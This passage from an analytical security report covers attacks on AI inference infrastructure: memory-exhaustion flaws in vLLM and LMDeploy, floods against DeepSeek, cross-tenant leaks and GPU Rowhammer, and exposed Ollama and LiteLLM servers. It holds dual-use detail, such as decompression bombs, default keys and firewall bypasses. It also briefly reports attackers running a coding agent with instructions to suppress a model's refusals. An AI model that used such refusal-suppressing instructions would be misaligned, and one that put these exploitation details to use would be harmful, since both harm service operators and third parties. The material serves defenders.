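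These limits help only if the server applies them before it processes a request. Lutra Security lists a vLLM flaw, published in August 2026, in two routes that turn token numbers back into text. A caller with a key could submit large structures, which vLLM processed before enforcing its limits on length, tokens and number of sequences. Version 0.26.0 fixed the flaw.

### A small file that becomes a large picture

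Images can use up main memory before the model receives anything. An image of 20,000 by 20,000 pixels has 400 million pixels and takes up 1.2 GB once decoded, with one byte for each of three colour channels. Models usually work with fractional numbers, and converting each value to a 32-bit float quadruples the size to 4.8 GB. If the server still holds the decoded image during the conversion, it needs 6 GB for one request.

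This calculation does not depend on the size of the compressed file. A picture in a single colour compresses so well that its PNG file could be little more than a megabyte, and an upload limit of 10 megabytes would let it through. Servers often shrink pictures before passing them to the model, but they generally have to decode them first.

A better check uses the width and height, which the file declares near its beginning, so the program can reject the picture before decoding it. By default, Pillow, the usual Python library for images, rejects pictures of more than about 179 million pixels, which would include the one above. The largest picture it accepts still takes up about 2.1 GB as 32-bit floats.

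CVE-2026-116177 involves this limit. According to *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026), the code that prepares images for Nemotron-VL, a family of NVIDIA models, changed Pillow's limit when it started. The setting applies to the whole process, so the change also affected other code. A caller without a login could then exhaust the server's memory with a crafted image. Presumably the new value was far too high or removed the limit.

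The flaw affects versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x and has a severity score of 7.5. Ferris wrote on October 26 that vLLM had patched it that week, but the fix came in version 0.25.0, which must be older because vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* was already online in late August. Operators who kept up with new versions were therefore protected from the flaw well before the notice appeared.

Ferris argues that 7.5 understates the practical risk because GPU servers are expensive to restart and often run jobs that cannot easily resume. That is a fair point about the cost of an outage, but it applies to any crash on such a server.

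### Limits in the wrong place

vLLM has had several similar flaws in audio and video, and in most of them it already had a limit. Corgea's *OOM Denial of Service via Audio Decompression Bomb* covers one in which vLLM checked the compressed size of an audio file but not its size after decoding. A 25 MB file, just within the limit, expanded to about 14.9 GB, almost 600 times as much. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-55646* describes a different mistake with the same limit. vLLM read the entire upload into memory and only then checked whether it was too big, so even a file that it went on to reject could exhaust the memory.

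In other cases, one code path skipped the limit. By default, vLLM takes at most 32 frames from a video. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-144* (2026) reports that vLLM did not apply this limit when a request supplied the frames as separate JPEG images. A decoded frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes about 6.2 MB, so 32 frames need about 200 MB but 5,000 need 31 GB. Version 0.19.0 fixed the flaw. A few months later, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-78684* (2026) recorded a missing pixel limit in another video path, which used NVIDIA's DeepStream software and which an attacker could select in the request.

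Each new media format or decoder gives developers another place to forget a limit. A single check that every route has to pass through would be safer than a separate check in each, though it would still have to measure the decoded size. vLLM's published flaws are weak evidence that the project is careless, because a project that publishes its flaws tends to look worse than one that does not.

### Unlimited allocation in LMDeploy

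CVE-2026-137657 affects LMDeploy, an open-source inference server from the Chinese project InternLM. In LMDeploy's DistServe mode, some machines process prompts and others generate the answers. A proxy directs requests to both groups, and one of its routes prepares connections between the machines ahead of time.

According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-137657* (2026), this route in versions 0.9.0 to 0.18.0 sets no limit on the resources it reserves and requires no login, so an outsider can use it to exhaust the proxy's memory. If all customers' requests pass through the proxy, its failure could also leave the GPU machines behind it running with nothing to do. Ordinary customers don't need the route, so the missing login check is as much a part of the problem as the missing limit.

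The record appeared on November 26, 2026, and OffSeq listed no known exploitation the next day, which is too early to mean much. The security company VulnCheck scored the flaw 7.5 under CVSS version 3.1 and 8.7 under version 4.0, although both assessments describe only the same loss of availability. GitHub also gave 8.7 under version 4.0 to the LiteLLM flaw that let a user with a key run commands. Two flaws with the same score can call for very different responses. The lack of a login requirement raises LMDeploy's score, but most operators would surely rather restart a proxy than replace every key their gateway holds.

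### Traffic floods on DeepSeek and later outages

Attackers can flood a service without exploiting a software flaw. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines send traffic at once, so blocking a single address does not stop the attack. Attackers often use a botnet, a network of hijacked devices controlled by one operator. Some floods fill the network connection. Others consist of complete web requests, which can do more damage to an AI service because each request that reaches the model uses GPU time.

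The best-documented case is that of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. On January 27, 2025, it limited new registrations and blamed "large-scale malicious attacks", according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. Existing users could still log in. Bajwa (2025) reported the same announcement for Reuters in *DeepSeek limits registrations due to cyber attack*. DeepSeek did not specify the type of attack, so the details come from security companies.

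XLab, a Chinese security laboratory, dated the start of the floods to January 3 or 4. Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* reports XLab's finding that the attackers changed their methods on January 27 and 28, which made the floods harder to stop and affected registration. XLab also saw many attempts to guess passwords, which target accounts rather than capacity. For a time, DeepSeek restricted registration mainly to people with Chinese mobile numbers.

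NSFOCUS, a company that sells protection against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, detected three waves of attacks on the address of DeepSeek's API, on January 25, 26 and 27, according to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks*. The waves lasted 35 minutes on average, or less than two hours in total, but the disruption lasted for days. Either much of the attack was aimed elsewhere or something else contributed, possibly the load from new users, since DeepSeek had just become hugely popular.

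DeepSeek moved the interface to a new address, and the attackers soon followed. NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* treats this as a sign that the attackers were a professional team. The inference is weak, because a public service has to publish its new address for customers to find it. A botnet that looks up the service's name before each wave would find the new address automatically.

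There is better evidence that the attackers hired botnets. Two botnets joined the attacks before the end of January, and the number of attack commands rose more than a hundredfold, according to Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times*. XLab observed that both botnets regularly attacked unrelated targets in many countries, as a service for hire would. Antiy's *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek* (2025) names them as RapperBot and HailBot, relying on XLab for the link to DeepSeek. However, the number of commands is a poor measure of traffic, because a single command can activate a few devices or thousands.

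Tencent Technical Engineering's *Inside the RapperBot DDoS Botnet* reports that US authorities dismantled RapperBot and that police arrested its alleged operator in August 2025. Its customers can still hire another botnet.

Later floods on large AI providers are much less well documented, although outages have been frequent. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within hours of each other on September 3, 2026, but none of the companies' explanations involved a flood. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports those explanations: a routing error at OpenAI, an infrastructure problem at Anthropic, and an outage at the Memphis computing centre of SpaceXAI, which runs Grok. Public information did not establish whether the failures had a common cause.

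Outage counts are also inconclusive. The network-testing company Ookla analysed users' problem reports for four AI services and found that days of serious disruption rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, with Claude accounting for 39 of the 51 (Advanced Television, *AI risk surface has shifted*, 2026). A day counted if a service received more than ten times its median number of reports over the whole study period. A service that gained many users would therefore exceed the threshold more easily towards the end, even if it was no less reliable. The figures also do not distinguish attacks from faults or ordinary overload.

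### When the bill grows instead of the outage

Many cloud services scale automatically, adding machines when traffic rises. During a flood, this can keep the service running, but its owner pays for the extra machines. An attack that causes financial harm this way is sometimes called "denial of wallet".

Suppose a service normally uses four GPU machines, each costing $30 an hour, and can grow to 40. If an attacker keeps it at the maximum for 12 hours, the extra cost is

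36 machines × $30 × 12 hours = $12,960.

The attacker may not need much traffic. If each machine has 160 GiB for its KV cache, as in the earlier example, four requests of 131,072 tokens fill it. Filling the 36 extra machines would then take 144 such requests, or about 72 megabytes of text. The attacker would have to keep replacing requests as they finished, but this would still take far less traffic than a flood meant to fill a network connection.

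Short bursts can be expensive because scaling software usually waits before removing machines, to avoid constantly starting and stopping them. With a 30-minute wait, three separate 35-minute waves would leave the owner paying for up to 195 minutes of extra capacity, although the attack lasted only 105. New GPU machines also need time to load the weights, so customers may face an outage before the owner receives a large bill.

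Scaling helps much less against a request that crashes a server. If a gateway automatically retries the failed request on another machine, the request may crash that one too. The owner then pays for a growing number of machines that are mostly reloading weights.

An attacker can run up the bill of a company that uses an outside provider's model, even though the company has no GPU memory of its own to exhaust. At $2 per million input tokens, a prompt of 131,072 tokens costs about 26 cents, and 10,000 such prompts cost about $2,600. If the company offers a free chat page, the attacker pays nothing. The company may not recognise this as an attack, because the service keeps working and the requests look like heavy use by a legitimate customer.

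An owner can cap the number of machines or the total spending, and quotas for each customer slow the growth of both. Once the service reaches an overall cap, however, it has to delay or turn away legitimate customers too, so the attacker still causes an outage. The right cap depends on whether an outage or a large bill would be worse. For example, a hospital may prefer to pay the bill to keep its service running, but a free demonstration can go offline overnight.

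## Failures of isolation between customers on shared hardware

Cloud providers often serve several customers, or tenants, from the same machines, because a GPU reserved for one customer may sit idle much of the time. Tenants are isolated if what each one receives depends only on its own input and on sharing that the tenants have accepted. Isolation fails if, outside that agreed sharing, one tenant's request changes another's answer or one tenant can read another's prompt.

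The exception for accepted sharing is necessary because inference servers share work on purpose. When many requests begin with the same instructions, the server can compute the KV cache for them once and reuse it. Reuse should not change the answers, but an unusually fast reply can reveal that someone else recently sent the same opening. Speed is harder to isolate than content because every request on a shared GPU slows the others a little. A realistic standard is that no customer can slow the others far out of proportion to its share of the machine.

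How far an attacker can get depends on what the service lets customers do. Anyone who can send prompts can reach the inference server. An attacker must be able to run programs on the GPU to attack its memory, and must be able to supply a container to use the container escape described below.

### Fuzzing with overlapping requests

In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues presented GRIEF, a fuzzer they built to find isolation failures in the inference server itself. GRIEF varies a timed list of events, called a trace, whereas most fuzzers vary the content of a single input. For example, a trace might consist of sending one request, sending another a few milliseconds later and then cancelling the first. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker is an ordinary customer who sends only valid requests and cannot choose a victim or see inside the server.

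GRIEF moves events in time, adds or removes them, and joins pieces of different traces. It keeps the traces that put the server under unusual strain. It can also line up two traces so that one fills the KV cache just as a burst of requests arrives from the other. It can keep a prompt's text fixed while changing what runs alongside it, so a changed answer cannot come from a changed prompt.

A changed answer can still be harmless noise. Even a model that always picks the likeliest next token can give different answers on different runs, because tiny rounding differences may tip a near tie. GRIEF therefore replays each suspicious trace and finds the first token at which the two answers differ. It then compares the log-probabilities that the replay assigned to the two tokens:

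gap = log p(replayed token) − log p(original token).

If the original token is among the top candidates and the gap is below a set tolerance, GRIEF dismisses the case. For example, probabilities of 41% and 40% are nearly tied, with a gap of about 0.02. Probabilities of 95% and 0.1% give a gap of about 6.9, which suggests that something in the server changed the calculation. On servers that report how they use their cache blocks, GRIEF also looks for blocks that turn up in the wrong request. It reports these anomalies only if they recur in at least two thirds of the reruns.

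The team ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, with a model of only half a billion parameters so that tests ran quickly. Of the 15 potential vulnerabilities that the paper reports, its table of results itemises only 13:

| Failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted or mixed-up state | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 |

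The table covers all 10 confirmed vulnerabilities, so the missing two are presumably unconfirmed. Simple overload is an unlikely cause of the failures, because the team ran a tiny model on an H100, a powerful data-centre GPU. The team tested only its own servers, so the campaigns don't show how often the failures would occur on a busy commercial service.

### Cache contamination or rounding?

An inference server frees a request's cache blocks when the request ends and gives them to another request. If the new request reads a block before filling it with its own results, the model works partly from data left by the earlier request. Zhao and colleagues believe they found such a flaw in vLLM.

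To measure the flaw's effect, the researchers gave a larger model, Qwen3-8B, mathematical word problems with known answers. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside an ordinary request, and ten times alongside a request designed to trigger the flaw. In one problem, a mother receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and another 15 from her own mother. When the problem ran alone, the model gave the correct total of 87 every time. Alongside the trigger, it left out the friend's 24 and answered 63 every time, in fluent, properly formatted text.

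The attacker could not control the content of the corrupted answers. When the team replaced the trigger's text with each of two unrelated texts, the corrupted answers stayed bit-for-bit identical. This fits poorly with the paper's description of a wrong value "copied from another request", because the three texts had no content in common that could have been copied.

The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2026-7141, but the entry was still marked as disputed in late October (OSV, *CVE-2026-7141*, 2026). According to GCVE (2026), the proposed patch did not fix the problem, and a third party has suggested a harmless cause. vLLM processes requests that arrive together as a group, and groups of different shapes can use different GPU routines, which round differently. If this is the cause, no data passes between customers.

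The published example fits the rounding explanation well. The model's two answers are the same word for word until one has "24 times 2" and the other "24 multiplied by 2". A rounding difference could change which of these phrases the model chooses, and the new wording could then lead it to a different sum. Rounding would also explain why unrelated triggers produce identical wrong answers, because it would depend on the shape of the group and not on the trigger's content.

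There is evidence for contamination too. GRIEF's probability check is meant to reject near ties, an ordinary companion request did not change the answers, and the paper counts all seven findings of this type as confirmed by developers. But the paper does not give the probabilities at the word where the example diverges. vLLM has a setting that makes results independent of grouping. If the model still answered 63 in a rerun with that setting on, different grouping could not be the cause.

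Under the strict definition of isolation, even rounding would be a failure, because another customer's request changed the answer. It would be much less serious, since an attacker could neither read nor choose anything. Until somebody settles the question, CVE-2026-7141 is weaker evidence of a new kind of vulnerability than it first appears. The dispute does not cover the other findings.

### One customer stalls or crashes the server

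The slowdown in vLLM is much easier to verify. Eight simulated customers first completed 3,618 requests, with a median wait of 12.1 milliseconds for the first token. Another client then sent the same valid request repeatedly, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the customers' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds, and then none did. When the client stopped, the median wait fell to 12.2 milliseconds.

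Zhao and colleagues report that the first token took 1,361 times as long as normal to arrive, although their medians imply about 1,550 times. The exact figure hardly matters, because most requests received no output.

A very long prompt can crowd out other customers by filling the KV cache, but this attacker's request did so by making vLLM's engine core do more work on the CPU for each token. The team traced the Linux kernel and found that it kept suspending the engine core, which left the GPU idle between batches. A fairer scheduler inside vLLM would not have helped, because the scheduler runs in the process that Linux was suspending. The server stayed up and reported no errors, so an operator would have to monitor waiting times to notice the attack.

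The SGLang crash involved LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a shared model and let a provider serve many customers' versions of it from one GPU. The crash occurred when the cache was under heavy pressure, prompts varied in length, and requests for the base model and for different adapters arrived in a burst. The server accepted each request on its own, but together they caused the scheduler's list of active adapters to differ from the adapters actually loaded, and a built-in check stopped the program.

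GRIEF found this after about two minutes, and its trace of 53 events crashes a fresh server in about ten seconds. The server continues to answer other requests for a while, so its log shows normal activity just before the crash, and an operator could easily blame the wrong customer. A record of request arrival times, like the one GRIEF keeps, makes the cause much easier to find.

### Leftover data in GPU memory

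Data can also leak below the inference server, in the GPU's own memory. LeftoverLocals, disclosed in January 2024, was a failure to clear that memory between programs. The Triton flaw, which let a client register the server's private memory as its own, was a software mistake that an ownership check could fix.

A program running on a GPU keeps the numbers it is working on in small, fast areas called local memory. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) reports that on some GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination, the next program to use an area could read what the previous one had left there. In the company's demonstration, one user's program reconstructed another user's conversation with a language model running in llama.cpp, even when the two users were in separate containers. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a consumer graphics card, about 5.5 megabytes leaked each time the GPU ran a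 program.

The containers made no difference because they separate files and processes but not the contents of a GPU's local memory. But the attacker had to run a program on the same GPU, which a customer of an ordinary chat service cannot do.

Tests did not find the problem on NVIDIA GPUs, according to CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reports. That makes it much less important for AI services, many of which run on NVIDIA hardware. But it still matters for any provider that shares a GPU between customers, because the provider has to know that every type of memory is cleared before the next customer uses the GPU.

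### Flipping bits in GPU memory

An attacker can sometimes change data without having access to it. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Repeatedly reading one row can drain charge from the rows next to it until a 1 becomes a 0 or the reverse. This attack, called Rowhammer, exploits the physics of the chip, so a program can damage someone else's data without causing a memory overflow.

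Memory chips refresh every row regularly. Modern chips also detect rows that a program reads unusually often and give the neighbouring rows an extra refresh. But a chip can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers evade this defence by reading many decoy rows as well.

*GPUHammer* (2025) showed that Rowhammer works on an NVIDIA GPU. Its tests produced eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. They produced none on a rented A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory, or on a laptop RTX 3080. The researchers used such flips to damage a model's weights and reduce its accuracy.

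Three more attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, followed in 2026. They targeted the GPU's page tables, which record which parts of memory each program may use. Flipping one bit in an entry can make the entry point to another program's memory. The attackers could then reach the computer's main memory and take over the whole machine.

These attacks still produced few flips, and error-correcting memory (ECC) stopped them. ECC stores extra check bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit. NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) reported an attack that defeats ECC.

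Earlier attacks read the decoy rows as often as the rows that did the damage. GPUs tend to merge repeated reads of the same row, so adding more reads achieved little. Lin and colleagues found a way to keep the reads separate. They also inferred that the chip applies its extra refreshes much less often than earlier work had assumed, which let them concentrate their reads on the damaging rows.

The new attack caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000 and about 378,000 on the more vulnerable A5000. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 23,500 times, compares the new attack on an A5000 with GPUHammer on an A6000. When the team ran both attacks on the same cards, the increase was 143-fold on the A5000 and 2,602-fold on the A6000. With ECC off, the increase on the A6000 cut the time needed to find a usable flip and take control through the page tables from almost 22 hours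 to about a minute.

### Where error correction fails

The GPUs that Lin and colleagues examined appear to keep one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. The hardware can repair one flipped bit in such a group, and can detect two but not repair them. Three flips can look like a single flip somewhere else, in which case the hardware changes a correct bit and reports a successful repair.

With ECC on, the team hammered four sections of the A6000's memory and caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not repair, plus one that it wrongly reported as repaired. On this card, each unrepairable error kills every program on the GPU and forces a reset. At 23.5 such errors a day, one occurs after about 61 minutes of hammering. If each repair takes 18 minutes, a figure the paper takes from earlier research on data centres, the GPU is out of service for

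18 ÷ (61 + 18) = 23% of the time.

That assumes the provider lets the same customer back in after every crash. Each such error also causes a more lasting problem, because the GPU replaces the damaged memory row with one of a limited number of spares. The A6000 ran out of spares in one section of memory within 18 hours and then qualified for return as defective.

Both types of error also allowed a takeover. Falsely repaired errors let the team gain root on the host computer even when the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, was on. After a detected error, the GPU takes up to 10 milliseconds to stop the attacker's program, but with the IOMMU off, the team needed less than one millisecond to gain root. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack itself took under two minutes.

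The evidence for defeating ECC comes from a single card in the team's laboratory, with no other customer using it. It shows that someone who can run programs on the GPU could take over the machine, but the team did not steal another customer's data. A shared GPU might be harder to attack this way, because the attacker has to predict where data lies in memory and other customers' programs would make that harder.

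The bit flips also occurred on real cloud hardware. Lin and colleagues rented an A4000, an A4500 and an A5000, and the provider did not let them turn ECC on. They attacked only their own virtual machines. ECC takes 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%, which gives providers some reason to leave it off, but these results make that a poor choice on a GPU that runs untrusted code.

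The attack produced no bit flips on the A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090, A30 or several other cards, mostly of a newer generation. These cards may be safe, or the attack may need a different pattern of reads to work on them. The paper reports no tests on the H100 or its successors. NVIDIA describes a feature called error containment, which is meant to keep unaffected programs running when memory fails. According to Lin and colleagues, data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards have it. Containment would reduce the outages, but it does not help with an error that the hardware wrongly records as repaired.

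NVIDIA revised its advice in August. According to a summary by OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for researchers, NVIDIA recommends that owners turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares a GPU. A driver update alone does not fully solve the problem. NVIDIA did not assign a CVE number, so operators who rely on CVE-based scanners may never learn of the problem.

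### Escaping from a container

Customers who rent GPU time often supply their own containers. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives these containers access to the GPU by running small programs called hooks on the host while each container starts. The vulnerability CVE-2025-23266 arose because a hook ran with the host's privileges but accepted settings from the container image, which a customer can write. A malicious image could therefore make the host run the customer's code before the container's restrictions applied.

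Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that the flaw gave the container full root access to the host and that the malicious image needed only three lines. On a host with several customers' containers, root access exposes all their data and models. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0. NVIDIA's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), also lists data tampering and denial of service as possible results. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed the flaw.

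In 2024, researchers had already reported a similar container escape in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, and NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete. Such flaws are hard to avoid entirely because the toolkit has to act on the host for a container that the host should not trust.

Wiz demonstrated the 2025 escape at the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin and won $30,000, according to *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*, a news report reposted by Brownie2019. This is good evidence that the escape works, but the demonstration was not on a cloud provider's production system. CISA knew of no exploitation as of July 18, 2025, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, but that was within days of the disclosure.

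The damage from a container escape depends on whether customers share a machine. If each customer's containers run in a separate virtual machine, an escape gives the customer root access only to a machine it already rents. If customers share a machine, one malicious image is enough to reach other customers' containers. The intruders in Microsoft's Kestra case reached neighbouring containers without a container-escape flaw.

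### Dedicated hardware and confidential computing

Few of these failures have been shown on a commercial cloud:

| Failure | Where researchers showed it | What the attacker must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answers, stalls and crashes in the inference server | Their own servers | Send requests |
| LeftoverLocals | Test devices, including a consumer graphics card | Run programs on the GPU |
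| Bit flips with ECC off | Three rented cloud GPUs and one local GPU | Run programs on the GPU |
| Takeover with ECC on | One local GPU | Run programs on the GPU |
| Container escape | A hacking contest | Supply a container |

Providers sell inference servers, GPUs and whole hosts as "dedicated". A dedicated inference server stops other customers' requests from changing or delaying a customer's answers, although a company's own users can still interfere with each other. A dedicated GPU also keeps other customers' programs out of the GPU's memory while the customer is using it. But if customers share the host, an attacker who takes it over through a GPU or a container can still reach the others on it. Only a dedicated host has no other customers on it, and it costs more because nobody else can use its idle time.

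The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the GPUThor researchers advise against sharing a GPU between customers who do not trust each other. The researchers add that an unshared GPU is still at risk if it runs untrusted code. A company that lets its users run their own GPU programs therefore cannot remove the risk just by renting a whole GPU.

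In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that even the host's administrator cannot read it, and the customer can check which software is running before sending any data. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can support this. An intruder who escapes a container and has root on the host should therefore be unable to read the memory of other customers' virtual machines, but could still shut them down.

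Confidential computing would not prevent the failures that GRIEF found. When many customers share one inference server, the server has to process all their requests unencrypted inside the protected machine. The effect of confidential computing on bit flips is uncertain. Encryption can hide data from an attacker without preventing damage to it. GPUThor did not study confidential computing, and the four cards on which its attack worked do not support the technology.

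## Exposed services and forged requests on the network

Many attacks on AI services require neither a memory error nor a shared machine. Some services are open to the internet without a password, so anyone who finds them can use them. Others require a key but accept the example key printed in their documentation. Even a service with a strong key can be vulnerable if it fetches web addresses for its users, because an attacker may be able to make it send requests into its own internal network.

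The owner of an open service has to close it off or add a login, and the owner of a service that uses the example key has to change the key. These measures don't stop someone with a valid login from misusing a field that accepts web addresses. Preventing that usually requires a change to the code.

### How an Ollama server ends up on the open internet

Ollama is a free program for running language models on a user's own computer. By default, it accepts connections only from that computer. It requires no login, which is reasonable while other computers can't reach it. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* points out that a single configuration change opens it to the internet.

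*Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how an owner can expose an Ollama server by accident. Ollama's example for the container software Docker makes the server reachable from outside the host. If the owner then blocks the port with ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, the server is still exposed because Docker routes the traffic around that firewall.

Anyone who reaches such a server can list and run its models, and can make it download, copy or create models. In versions before 0.17.1, the flaw CVE-2026-7482 also let strangers read parts of the server's memory.

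### Counting open servers

Published counts of open Ollama servers range from under 8,000 to 175,000. They come from SentinelLABS, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, and a November scan by the security company Rapid7, which Cornelißen describes.

| Source | Period | Servers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
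| Censys | One day in September 2025 | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys | Scan of every port |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 | Every host seen at least once |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | About 12,000 | Scan |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Over 25,000 | Search on Shodan, an index of internet-connected machines |
| Rapid7, in Cornelißen | November 10, 2026 | 7,675 | Scan that read the model lists |

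The largest figure includes hosts that were never all online at the same time. About 63,000 of them, or 36%, appeared only once. Some owners may have noticed their mistake, and some home computers may have changed their internet address and been counted again. SentinelLABS also found that a persistent core of about 23,000 hosts produced most of the observations. This smaller number is a better guide to how many servers stay open for long.

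Decoy servers, or honeypots, which imitate vulnerable servers to record attacks, also inflate the counts. Censys suspected decoys because over half the open servers were in one of Amazon's networks. More than 70% of those hosts ran 49 or more services, while no host at the German provider Hetzner ran more than 26. Excluding hosts with more than 45 services halved the total.

Censys then sent two harmless questions to the remaining 10,600 servers, and about 1,500 answered at least one. The others may have timed out or had no working model at the time, so the number of usable servers was probably higher.

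It is hard to tell whether exposure is growing. The network company Cisco found 1,139 Ollama servers on Shodan in September 2025, and insecurestack repeated the search seven months later and found 22 times as many. Insecurestack accepts that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama but doubts that this explains the whole increase. However, Censys counted 21,100 hosts, including decoys, that same September, and compared with that figure the increase is only about a fifth.

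Rapid7's lower figure also does not prove that owners have been closing their servers. For Germany, LeakIX counted 1,364 in February, the later Shodan search found 3,550, and Rapid7 counted 1,306 in November. The Shodan search probably counts more broadly, though the German total could have more than doubled and then fallen back.

*Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports Censys' finding that AI-related infrastructure exposed online grew by 63% in nine months. This category is much broader than open Ollama servers, so the figure does not measure how many servers lack a password.

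Scans also don't reliably show who owns a server. One at an address in Amazon's network could belong to a bank or a student. LeakIX concludes that the open servers "aren't hobbyist setups on home networks", but the four hosting networks it names account for only about a third of the 12,000 servers it counted. SentinelLABS attributed 32% of hosts to the largest cloud companies and another 32% to telephone and home networks, and could not classify 16%.

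### What strangers do with open servers

Rapid7 checked the servers' lists of installed models for signs of strangers, because any model a stranger downloads or creates appears there. It found such signs on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers, or 55%. Of these, 1,817 had loaded a model from a bare IP address. Whoever runs that address learns from the download that the server accepts commands and can make outgoing connections. Some signs dated from June and were still there in November, so the owners had apparently not checked for months.

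Other signs are ambiguous. The names GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus appeared on 1,190 servers in total, although nobody can download these models. Rapid7 suspects that the servers run small models under false names. Someone might rename a model to sell access to it as something better, but a decoy server could also use famous names to attract attackers.

The most worrying signs were on 55 servers, where model names contained encoded paths to password files, cloud settings and other secrets. These paths indicate what the visitors were looking for, but not whether they obtained it. The method resembles the exploitation of a flaw that Ollama fixed in version 0.1.34, but Rapid7 did not know which versions the servers ran.

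Strangers may also be able to spend the owner's money without exploiting any flaw. On 79% of the servers, the list of models included at least one that runs in Ollama's own cloud. If the owner has signed the server in to an Ollama account, a stranger could use that account. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it could not tell how many servers were signed in.

Decoys provide better evidence of what visitors do, although their operators usually sell security products. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. In four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, but roughly three quarters of the requests were only for information such as the model list or the software version. Only about 6% of the addresses sent a request for a model to generate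 anything. Most visitors were apparently collecting targets for themselves or others.

Some visitors use exposed models to run tools for attacking other systems. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, caught three operators doing this through its decoys. Two of the tools were automated frameworks for breaking into computers, and the third was a coding agent with instructions designed to suppress a model's refusals. An open server can therefore contribute to attacks on third parties while its owner pays for the computing.

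### The example key in LiteLLM's setup guide

LiteLLM's master key is the administrator's password for the gateway, and the setup guide uses "sk-1234" as an example. In February 2026, Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways through Shodan and tested whether they accepted this key. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that 294 (9.6%) did.

That figure combines two mistakes. On 191 of the 294 gateways, the owner had set no master key, so they would have accepted anything. Before version 1.82.0-stable, a gateway without a master key gave every caller full administrator rights, so an upgrade should protect this group. The other 103, or 3.4% of the sample, still had the example key and need a new one.

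The percentage applies only to gateways visible to Shodan. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* cites Wiz's estimate that roughly a third of cloud environments contain LiteLLM. Many of those gateways are presumably on private networks, where a weak key is less dangerous but still usable by an intruder. Decoys could also have inflated the percentage, since a decoy would probably be configured to accept the example key. A second scan in August found more than 85,000 instances, but Wiz believes that most were decoys or test systems, so there is no usable current figure.

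According to Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server*, the great majority of traffic to its decoy gateways came with no key or with a default one. Attackers used the default key to request the files where LiteLLM stores its secrets, to create new keys and to delete models.

A gateway administrator can read the provider keys and the prompts and answers that pass through. Administrators can also register a program that the gateway starts on its own machine. This feature is meant for connecting models to outside tools, and The Hacker News (2026) describes it as a design trade-off that patches do not change. Anyone with the master key can therefore run code on the gateway.

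This makes it hard to score flaws that require an administrator account. One such flaw, CVE-2026-59821, affects versions before 1.82.0-stable. Wiz showed that an administrator could use it to run code as root inside the gateway's container. LiteLLM's maintainers scored it only 2.1 because an attacker must already have high privileges. That score makes sense for a gateway with a secret key, but on the 294 gateways, anyone on the internet had those privileges.

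Under LiteLLM's security policy, attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as a missing master key, are "explicitly not in scope". On September 9, the setup guide still used the example key, with a comment below it telling owners to replace it. Making the gateway refuse to start with a publicly known key would protect owners who overlook the comment.

### The dispute over Ray

A similar disagreement over Ray has lasted longer and done more damage. Ray is an open-source program that spreads Python work over many machines, and companies use it to train and serve models. Users submit programs, called jobs, and the cluster runs them. In 2023, security researchers reported that the interface for submitting jobs required no login, so anyone who could reach it could run code. The flaw is listed as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8.

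Anyscale, the company behind Ray, fixed several other flaws reported at about the same time but disputed this one. It argued that Ray's documentation restricts the software to strictly controlled networks. Ray is meant to run submitted code, so in the company's view the lack of a login was a design decision, and owners had to block outsiders at the network level.

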